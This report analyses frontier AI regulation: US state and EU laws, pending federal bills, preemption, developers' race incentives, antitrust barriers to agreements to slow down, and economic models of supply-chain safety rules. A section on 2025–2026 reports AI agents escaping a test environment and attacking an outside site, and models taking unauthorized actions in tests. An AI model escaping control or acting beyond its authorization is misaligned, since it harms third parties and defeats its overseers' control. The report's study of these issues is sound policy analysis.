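# Regulating frontier AI development: effects on safety and on the pace of deployment

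## What would be regulated, and which rules exist now?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Frontier AI regulation is the law and policy that governs the companies that train them, called frontier developers. The American companies that most proposals target are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. As of 4 December 2026, the European Union and California have binding rules in force for these companies. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government runs a voluntary programme, and stricter federal proposals are still bills or outlines of bills.

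The American laws cover a narrow class of harm, which legislators call catastrophic risk. The engrossed (pre-signature) text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bipartisan bill in Congress, has nearly the same wording and adds cyber weapons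 to the first item. Biased hiring software and lost jobs fall outside the definition, regardless of severity.

### From training to release

Developers train a model by running arithmetic operations over text, code and images to adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. The total number of operations is the training compute, and the usual American threshold is 10^26. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, but a hundred thousand such chips running at full speed would take less than twelve days. After this initial training, developers train the model further on particular skills, and both the Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act count that compute too.

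When a company trains a large model, a government could require it to give notice of the run, secure the weights, or get permission to begin. The EU requires notice. The state laws do less at this stage. Starting a run above the threshold makes a company a "frontier developer", but most of the duties come later.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of the model inside the company that built it. Staff may have it write code or run experiments for months before any customer sees it, and some of that work goes into building the next model. Much of the law does not cover this stage. Both the Illinois text and the FRONTIER Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not owe the public report on deployment while only the company uses the model. Other provisions partly fill this gap. Large developers in Illinois will have to send the state's emergency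 management agency a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend internal use in an emergency.

Most rules start to apply at release, when the company makes the model available to customers or the public. Illinois requires the developer to publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deployment, so publishing on launch day is enough. After release, the developer's main duty is to report accidents. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury.

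### Five choices in any regime

Lawmakers regulating frontier AI have to decide what makes a company subject to the law, when its duties must be met, what those duties are, who judges compliance, and what the penalties are for violations.

Compute is the most popular trigger because a company knows how much it will use before training starts, and nobody has to test the model. But compute is a stand-in for capability, and better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The FRONTIER Act's drafters tell the responsible official to take algorithmic progress into account, but the bill text lets that official only *increase* the threshold. If developers could reach a dangerous capability with fewer than 10^26 operations, the official could not lower the threshold to cover it without a new act of Congress.

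Most of the laws add a size test to keep the heavier duties off small firms. Illinois sets the threshold at $500 million in revenue in the previous year, which would exclude a laboratory with billions from investors but hardly any customers. The FRONTIER Act's test covers the preceding 36 months and requires both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. This would cover more laboratories of this kind, but still not one that sells nothing. A higher tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

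A third way is to test for the dangerous capability itself. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) covers models whose cyber abilities pass a threshold in classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. This approach comes closest to what people are worried about, but nobody knows whether the rule applies to a model until someone has tested it, and under this order participation is voluntary for developers.

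Drafters can tie a duty to an event, such as a release, or to the calendar, such as a yearly audit. A developer can delay a duty tied to release by keeping a model in-house for longer, which it may want to do anyway for other reasons. It can't delay a yearly audit this way.

Disclosure requirements are the lightest form of regulation. Mandatory outside audits are stricter, and requiring government approval before training or release is stricter still. Some bills would ban certain work outright. Liability works differently because the company has no requirements to meet in advance but pays for harm after it occurs.

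Under the state laws, developers write their own safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, and choose their own risk thresholds. The Illinois auditor then checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements, which include following that plan. The FRONTIER Act would go further for the largest companies by having federally licensed private bodies, called independent verification organizations, assess whether the safeguards are good enough. These organizations would have the difficult task of judging whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is how the Act defines "good enough".

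Maximum penalties vary by orders of magnitude. Illinois caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state attorney general can bring a case, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). For a company just over the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual sales. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation left uncorrected for a year could cost $365 million. The EU can fine a model provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

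### Rules in force and pending

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois statute as closely tracking the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. Illinois added an audit requirement, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state to require an audit of frontier developers. California has since passed a second law, SB 813, under which a state agency will designate expert verifiers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists duties for the agency and the verifiers, but no requirement that developers hire a verifier. The final version dropped a condition in earlier drafts that SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405, a companion bill on AI auditors, also became law.

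The EU AI Act covers more models. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, carries "systemic risk" and is therefore subject to heavier duties.

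In May this year, federal officials were considering whether to require government clearance before certain frontier models could be released, an approach one White House adviser compared to drug approval, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. But the order Trump signed in June includes a clause that bars interpreting it as authorizing mandatory licensing.

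In Congress, the FRONTIER Act has been in committee since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would halt advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules in place, and would punish some reckless breaches with up to 20 years in prison. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) covers Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, on developer liability.

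| Rule | Status on 4 December 2026 | Trigger | Main duty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Any general-purpose model; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model; above the line, also evaluate it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Regulation 2024/1689 |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Davis Wright Tremaine; CalMatters |
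| California SB 813 | Law since 9 September 2026; agency must act by 1 January 2028 | None for developers | State agency designates independent verifiers | CalMatters |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | Governor signed it 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | As SB 53, with a yearly independent audit | Illinois General Assembly; Latham & Watkins |
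| Executive Order 14409 | President signed it 2 June 2026; voluntary | Cyber capability, as the NSA director determines | Developers may give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Federal Register |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | In House committees | 10^26 operations, with two size tiers | Framework, audit, incident reports; outside verification for the largest | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
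| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | In committee in both chambers | 10^25 operations | Pause advanced development; ban superintelligence | The Standard |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposal | "Covered entities" | Keep the technical means to shut systems down | Crowell & Moring |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Harm from AI conduct that would be unlawful for a person | Developer pays damages | National Law Review |

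### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, by 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). From January the party will control committees, subpoenas and the calendar. It can open investigations without anyone else's consent, so those will probably come first. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, but no law requires the developers to comply.

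Passing statutes is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so even a united Democratic caucus has to find four Republicans. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to join them. Trump's administration has opposed binding safety mandates, and in September he settled for a voluntary accord with the companies. A strict bill therefore needs Trump to change his mind, or must be attached to legislation he can't easily veto, such as the annual defense bill.

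The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that a combined AI package might reach the floor in December. In early December, lawmakers still had not agreed on which ideas belong in a final law, according to an Associated Press story that WPXI carried. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) says a high-profile AI-enabled cyberattack could change the pace, which seems right, though no one can plan around such an attack.

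### One national rule or a federal floor

The question of preemption, or whether federal law should displace state laws on the same matter, has held up federal AI legislation for well over a year. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from adopting stricter rules, or a floor, which allows them to.

Federal attempts to limit state AI laws have had little success so far. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on them by 99 to 1, and an attempt to put a freeze in the defense bill also failed, as Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) recounts. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to litigate against state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. By May 2026 the task force existed but the list had stalled. In June Obernolte and Trahan released a broad draft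 that later became the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two industry associations among the draft's supporters and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, among its critics. The July version is narrower and would bar states from imposing new obligations on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave general law alone.

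The best argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains one model for the whole country. It cannot sensibly train a separate one for Illinois, so the strictest state effectively sets the rule for people who don't vote there. Supporters also cite the cost of complying with many state laws and competition with China. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican backer of the June draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

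The main argument for a federal floor, which states could exceed, is that Congress has been slow to act. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told MeriTalk that states had been the backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. A ceiling that is adequate in 2027 could be badly out of date two years later, and states would be barred from fixing it. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to prohibit preemption and to let states enforce the federal rules too.

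On frontier safety, the complaint that state laws form a patchwork looks weak for now. Three states have acted, and they copied each other. Illinois's law requires the state to recognize federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. Illinois also bars its cities from regulating AI, so its legislators evidently see the appeal of uniform rules. The complaint would be stronger if state laws began to diverge, and the Illinois audit requirement is a first step in that direction.

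But a ceiling can also have safety benefits. The July bill would replace three state laws with a federal one that covers every state and includes an emergency power to stop a model. The ceiling also helped win Republican support. Trahan is now reworking the bill to preempt only weaker state laws, Lau and colleagues note, citing Politico, and Obernolte has not signed on. This floor version would probably protect the public better if it passed, but it would need votes from four Republican senators and the president's signature without the concession that made the bill bipartisan.

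## Why do developers not slow down on their own?

Whether these rules are worth having depends on what developers would do without them. Frontier developers have selfish reasons to be careful, since a disaster traced to their model would drive away customers and probably bring lawsuits. But three things weaken those reasons.

Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, and a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a rushed release has one chance in a thousand of causing $10 trillion in damage, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can expect to lose at most $1 billion of that. If rushing earns it an extra $2 billion, its shareholders gain on average, while people outside the company bear at least $9 billion of the expected harm.

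Developers that delay also lose customers to rivals. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently put off training a model by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would cut a three-month lead roughly in half.

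Outsiders can't see how safe a model is. A customer can compare two models' prices and coding skills in an afternoon, but can't observe a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Customers therefore won't pay much extra for the safer model, so a company that spends heavily on safety has trouble earning the money back.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each earns 6. If both are fast, each earns 4, because accidents cost them money and neither gets ahead. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one earns 8 and the careful one 2.

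A company that moves fast earns 8 instead of 6 if its rival is careful, and 4 instead of 2 if its rival is also fast. Moving fast earns 2 more either way, so both companies do it and earn 4 each, although they would earn 6 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own choice.

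A penalty of more than 2 for moving fast makes caution the better choice. With a penalty of 3, a fast company earns 5 against a careful rival and 1 against a fast one, and it would earn more in both cases by being careful. But the company responds to the penalty it expects, so if a regulator catches only one breach in ten, the fine has to be more than 20.

A guarantee has to be conditional to work. Each company commits to caution only as long as the other is careful too, and each can check. Simply knowing that the rival will be careful doesn't help, because a company still gets 8 by rushing and only 6 by being careful. Under a conditional guarantee, neither company can rush while the other stays careful, so they choose between 6 each if both are careful and 4 each if both rush.

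Repeated play can have the same effect without a contract. A company that rushes gains 2 now but loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by rushing from then on. Caution can hold if each company gives every round at least half the weight of the one before. It breaks down if the companies can't see each other's choices, or if they think a single round could settle the race for good.

These payoffs leave out the effects on the public. If the companies each earned 7 when they all rushed, they would have no dilemma and would rush no matter how much risk that created for everyone else. An agreement between companies can only fix the part of the problem that hurts them.

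### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known formal model of this race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

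A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the parameter μ is high, differences in skill mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain equals the loss when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that is 1 or more. Otherwise, the chance of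 disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and their enmity.

The risk of disaster is higher when teams know each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, weaker teams take less care in the hope of winning, and a team's level of care is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams. If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead Δ over the runner-up allows, so *s* = Δ/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader with a lead of 0.2 runs an 80% risk of disaster.

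Setting *e* = 1 and μ = 2 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Nobody has measured *e* or μ for real companies, so only the direction of these results is useful. Halving enmity cuts the 60% to 20%. Extra teams nearly always add danger, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

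The result on information concerns what teams know about each other's *capability*, so it is not a general argument against transparency. Armstrong and colleagues did not model teams that can check each other's precautions, which the conditional guarantee requires. They also assumed one race with one winner, whereas real developers release a new model every few months and can change course in between. The model is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that the teams share fully in any disaster and so leaves out outsiders whose losses they could ignore.

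### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

A change to OpenAI's policy fits the pessimistic view. In April 2025 the company revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards its models need, and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This somewhat resembles the conditional guarantee, but OpenAI itself decides whether a rival has released such a system, and no rival has made a matching promise.

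In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to a prediction of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader becomes less cautious as its lead shrinks if teams know each other's capability. One reasonable defence of the change is that a careful company that falls far behind has little influence over what the others do. But it also means Anthropic would not pause in a close race, which is when the model puts the danger highest.

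Developers seem to have shown more voluntary restraint in the second half of 2026. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and work on its next-generation Astra model. OpenAI put the training pause at two weeks.

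Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorized actions during tests. The company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November, along with an experimental 14-day wait before it uses certain new models for capabilities research.

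These delays probably cost both companies money, so the simple two-company game can't fully explain their behavior. But most of the delays followed incidents, and a company whose agents keep breaking out of their tests has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. Axios observed in September that both companies were slowing some of their work and "neither is stopping."

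Amodei calls his theory of why restraint can spread the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in that practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes exert the same pressure, and that rivals can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them.

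In the two-company game, recruits and customers would have to be worth more than 2 to the careful company for this to work. That seems plausible for practices that require little sacrifice. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, and by the end of the month OpenAI had committed to independent evaluators. Giving up months of progress is a far greater sacrifice, and there is no comparable example of rivals copying it. Amodei runs one of the competitors, so he is not a neutral judge, and he concedes that his strategy works best for the leading company, whose lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic said in June that no company could manage the risk alone, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic AI Pause Sparks Alarm as Claude Team Warns Risks Could Spiral*, and Amodei now wants legislation to control the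 pace.

Outsiders can confirm very little of this restraint. Anyone can check that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but outsiders cannot check why, or whether OpenAI's staff are using it. A pause in training leaves no public trace. To verify the six-week delay, an outsider would need Anthropic's original schedule and its computing records, so for now outsiders have only Amodei's word for it. Embedded evaluators could check such claims if they had access to training records. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

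Whether others can see that a company has slowed down affects both public trust and the race between developers. If rivals can't see it, they have no reason to slow down in return.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

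Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which lists four layers of "controls and audits". A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. It should give an internal team the power to check that these controls work, and hire an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them too. An independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards.

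Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord "carries no legal weight", although Trump called it "morally binding". It has no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own assessor and the assessor's methods. The signatories wrote that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time. Trump said on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle" the technology.

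President Biden's White House got voluntary commitments from seven companies in 2023. Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) pointed out that those commitments also left open who would audit the systems or hold the companies accountable. The new accord is more specific about who inside a company should answer for safety. But the four layers are about checking models, and a company could adopt all of them without slowing down. In the two-company game, the accord adds no penalty for speed beyond some embarrassment.

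### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

The companies could escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues recommend agreements between teams, and even mergers. In the United States, however, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to slow down could well be one.

Holland & Knight explain that courts use two tests. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Other agreements, such as price fixing and bare agreements between competitors to restrict output, are illegal *per se*, which means the court does not consider their effects. A court could treat a promise to develop AI more slowly as a limit on output, and the firm warns that a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it.

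In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. AI developers would have to make a similar argument to defend an agreement to slow down.

The suspicion that an agreement to slow down would be anticompetitive has some basis. In the two-company game, mutual caution raises the companies' combined earnings from 8 to 12. An antitrust lawyer who saw two rivals agree to compete less and then earn 50% more would call it a cartel. Customers might get safer models, or they might just get worse models at higher prices.

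Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timeline. The second is much easier to defend under antitrust law, but it leaves the companies racing as before. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research, so it is of limited help to companies that want to agree *not* to do some research. A company can hire embedded evaluators without any agreement with its competitors.

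In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", and he mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers. A promise by the Justice Department not to sue would be the quickest fix, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Reliable protection would require an act of Congress covering federal, state and private claims.

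Such an exemption would have to name the limits that companies may agree on. Holland & Knight lists training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI as likely candidates. Congress would presumably keep agreements on prices or on dividing up customers under ordinary antitrust law, and have an agency approve and monitor each safety agreement so that companies could not use it to run a cartel.

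Congress could also set the limits itself. A company that follows a federal limit has made no agreement with its rivals, so it needs no antitrust exemption. The limit would also apply to developers who would never have signed a pact.

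## When does a safety rule raise safety, and when does it backfire?

Frontier developers can still choose how to comply with a legal limit. They also share the safety work with other companies, which adapt their models into products such as medical chatbots and booking assistants. If the law requires more safety work from one side, the other may do less. Two formal models of this supply chain give different results for how bad that problem is. A third model covers how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful.

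### A weak minimum on the wrong company

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game between a regulator, a developer and a specialist, which is a company that adapts the developer's model for one use. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. The developer builds the model to safety level *x*, and the specialist raises it to a final level *y*. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

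In the simplest version of the model, customers pay for safety, so a product with safety level *y* earns *y* in revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The developer adds *x* and pays *x*², and the specialist adds the rest and pays (*y* − *x*)². If they split the revenue evenly, the developer's profit is *y*/2 − *x*² and the specialist's is *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)². The units are arbitrary.

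Without a rule, the specialist, which moves last, adds safety until a further small step would cost as much as it earns. This happens at 0.25 regardless of what the developer did. The developer can therefore predict that any safety it leaves out will be missing from the final product and reduce its revenue, so it also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, because the developer can now stop doing safety work. The specialist has to supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market, and it stays because it still makes a profit of 0.0049. The developer loses 0.005 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs, and ends up with a profit of 0.245.

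A lower minimum can do more damage. At 0.38, the developer still gains slightly by doing nothing, and final safety falls by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, doing nothing would lose the developer too much revenue, so it behaves as before and the rule has no effect. At 0.50 or above, the rule can't backfire, because the specialist must deliver at least as much safety as the market already did.

| Legal minimum | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
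|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 on the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 on the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 on the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 on the developer, 1.00 on the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

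Laufer and colleagues use the 0.49 minimum and the pair in the last row as their own examples, and the other rows apply the same formulas. They prove that some minimum backfires for every revenue split that gives each company a share. The range of minimums that backfire widens as the developer's share grows, from 0.45 to 0.50 when it takes 20% of revenue to about 0.30 to 0.50 when it takes 80%.

The last row of the table shows that a minimum on each company doubles safety and raises both companies' earnings by a third compared with no rule. The companies can't reach this outcome through an informal agreement. Once the developer has put in 0.50, the specialist does best by adding only 0.25, which gives it 0.313 and leaves the developer with 0.125. The developer expects this and doesn't put in 0.50. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, but between a supplier and its customer instead of between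 rivals. The law stops the specialist from adding so little, so both companies might reasonably lobby for it.

In this model, a "weak" rule requires slightly less safety than companies would provide anyway, and a regulator may not know what that level is. A rule set slightly below current practice, so that most companies could comply, would therefore backfire. The American state laws avoid this problem because they put their duties on the developer. The result applies more to proposals to regulate only the *uses* of AI, not the underlying models.

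Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Rules backfired there too, again just below the unregulated safety level. In further simulations that varied how safety work affects the cost of performance, a rule on the specialist alone led the developer to spend only on performance and leave safety to the specialist. If that carries over to real companies, a badly placed safety rule could speed up capability development.

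### Auditing the provider or regulating its customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one model provider and several competing firms that use its model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. The provider first chooses an amount of safety training, *n*. Each firm then negotiates its access fee, adds its own safety training, *k*, and competes for customers. Both *n* and *k* count pieces of training data, and *n* includes a starting value of 1 for the safety the model already has.

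The firm's own data suits its business better than the provider's general data does. Tsoy captures this by giving each firm a total safety level of *k* + *n*^ρ, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. A firm keeps adding data until the next piece would cost more than it saves in accidents. What it saves depends on the total and not on who supplied it, so each firm has a target total, *k*ₘ, and fills whatever gap the provider leaves:

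*k* = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ)

Suppose the target is 10 and ρ is 0.5, so the provider's contribution is the square root of *n*. If the provider has *n* = 16, it contributes 4 and each firm adds 6. If an auditor makes the provider raise *n* to 36, its contribution rises to 6 and each firm cuts its own to 4. Every product's safety stays at 10, even though the provider has more than doubled its safety work.

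The firms fully offset the provider's work only until *n* reaches 100. Beyond that, the provider alone exceeds the firms' target and the firms have nothing left to cut, so further work by the provider raises the total. The table compares the two kinds of rule, starting from *n* = 16.

| Rule | Provider's *n* | Provider's contribution | Each firm adds | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
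| Provider must reach *n* = 36 | 36 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Provider must reach *n* = 144 | 144 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Firms must reach a total of 8 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Firms must reach a total of 12 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A modest audit can still be worth having even though it doesn't make anything safer, because it lowers the cost of safety by reducing duplicated work. Suppose there are 16 firms, and a piece of data costs the same for everyone. Going from *n* = 16 to 36 pieces of data costs the provider 20 but saves each firm 2, or 32 in all. The provider won't do this by itself because it recovers only part of the firms' savings through its fees. With flat subscription fees and equal bargaining power, it would choose *n* = 16, while *n* = 64 would be best for the industry as a whole.

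Tsoy finds that safety work also stays the same when the law shifts some of the accident costs that firms already bear to the provider, because the provider raises its fees. New penalties add an incentive to work on safety, but they also make the whole business less profitable, which weakens that incentive.

Competition between the user firms, by contrast, generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. Each firm pays for its own accidents, so a safer model gives it lower costs than its rivals, whereas in the race between developers safety only slowed a team down.

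### Why the two models disagree

In both models, a minimum safety standard for the finished product raises safety if it is higher than what the market would deliver and not so high that companies give up. A weak minimum for the user firms can reduce safety in the first model but has no effect in the second.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific reason. Without a rule, Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer does, so a developer that does less loses revenue. A legal minimum forces the specialist to make up the shortfall, which lets the developer do less without that loss. Tsoy's firms make up the shortfall with or without a law, so a weak law gives the provider no new opportunity to do less.

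Real companies could behave either way. A bank that will be blamed for its chatbot's mistakes probably has a target level of safety in mind and will do more if the underlying model is poor. A small app company that lacks the staff to retrain a model will do the same few checks on any model it buys. Weak regulation therefore looks like it could backfire in some industries, but not as a general rule.

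The offset is also less worrying for the catastrophes that American frontier laws cover. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller, more frequent errors that firms have their own reasons to prevent. A travel agency does nothing to stop its chatbot's underlying model from helping someone build a biological weapon, and has no reason to. Its target *k*ₘ in the formula would be close to zero for that kind of safety, so it would have no effort to withdraw, and extra work by the provider would raise total safety. This extrapolates from a model built for other harms, but it favors putting catastrophic-risk duties on the developer.

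### When slower adoption pays

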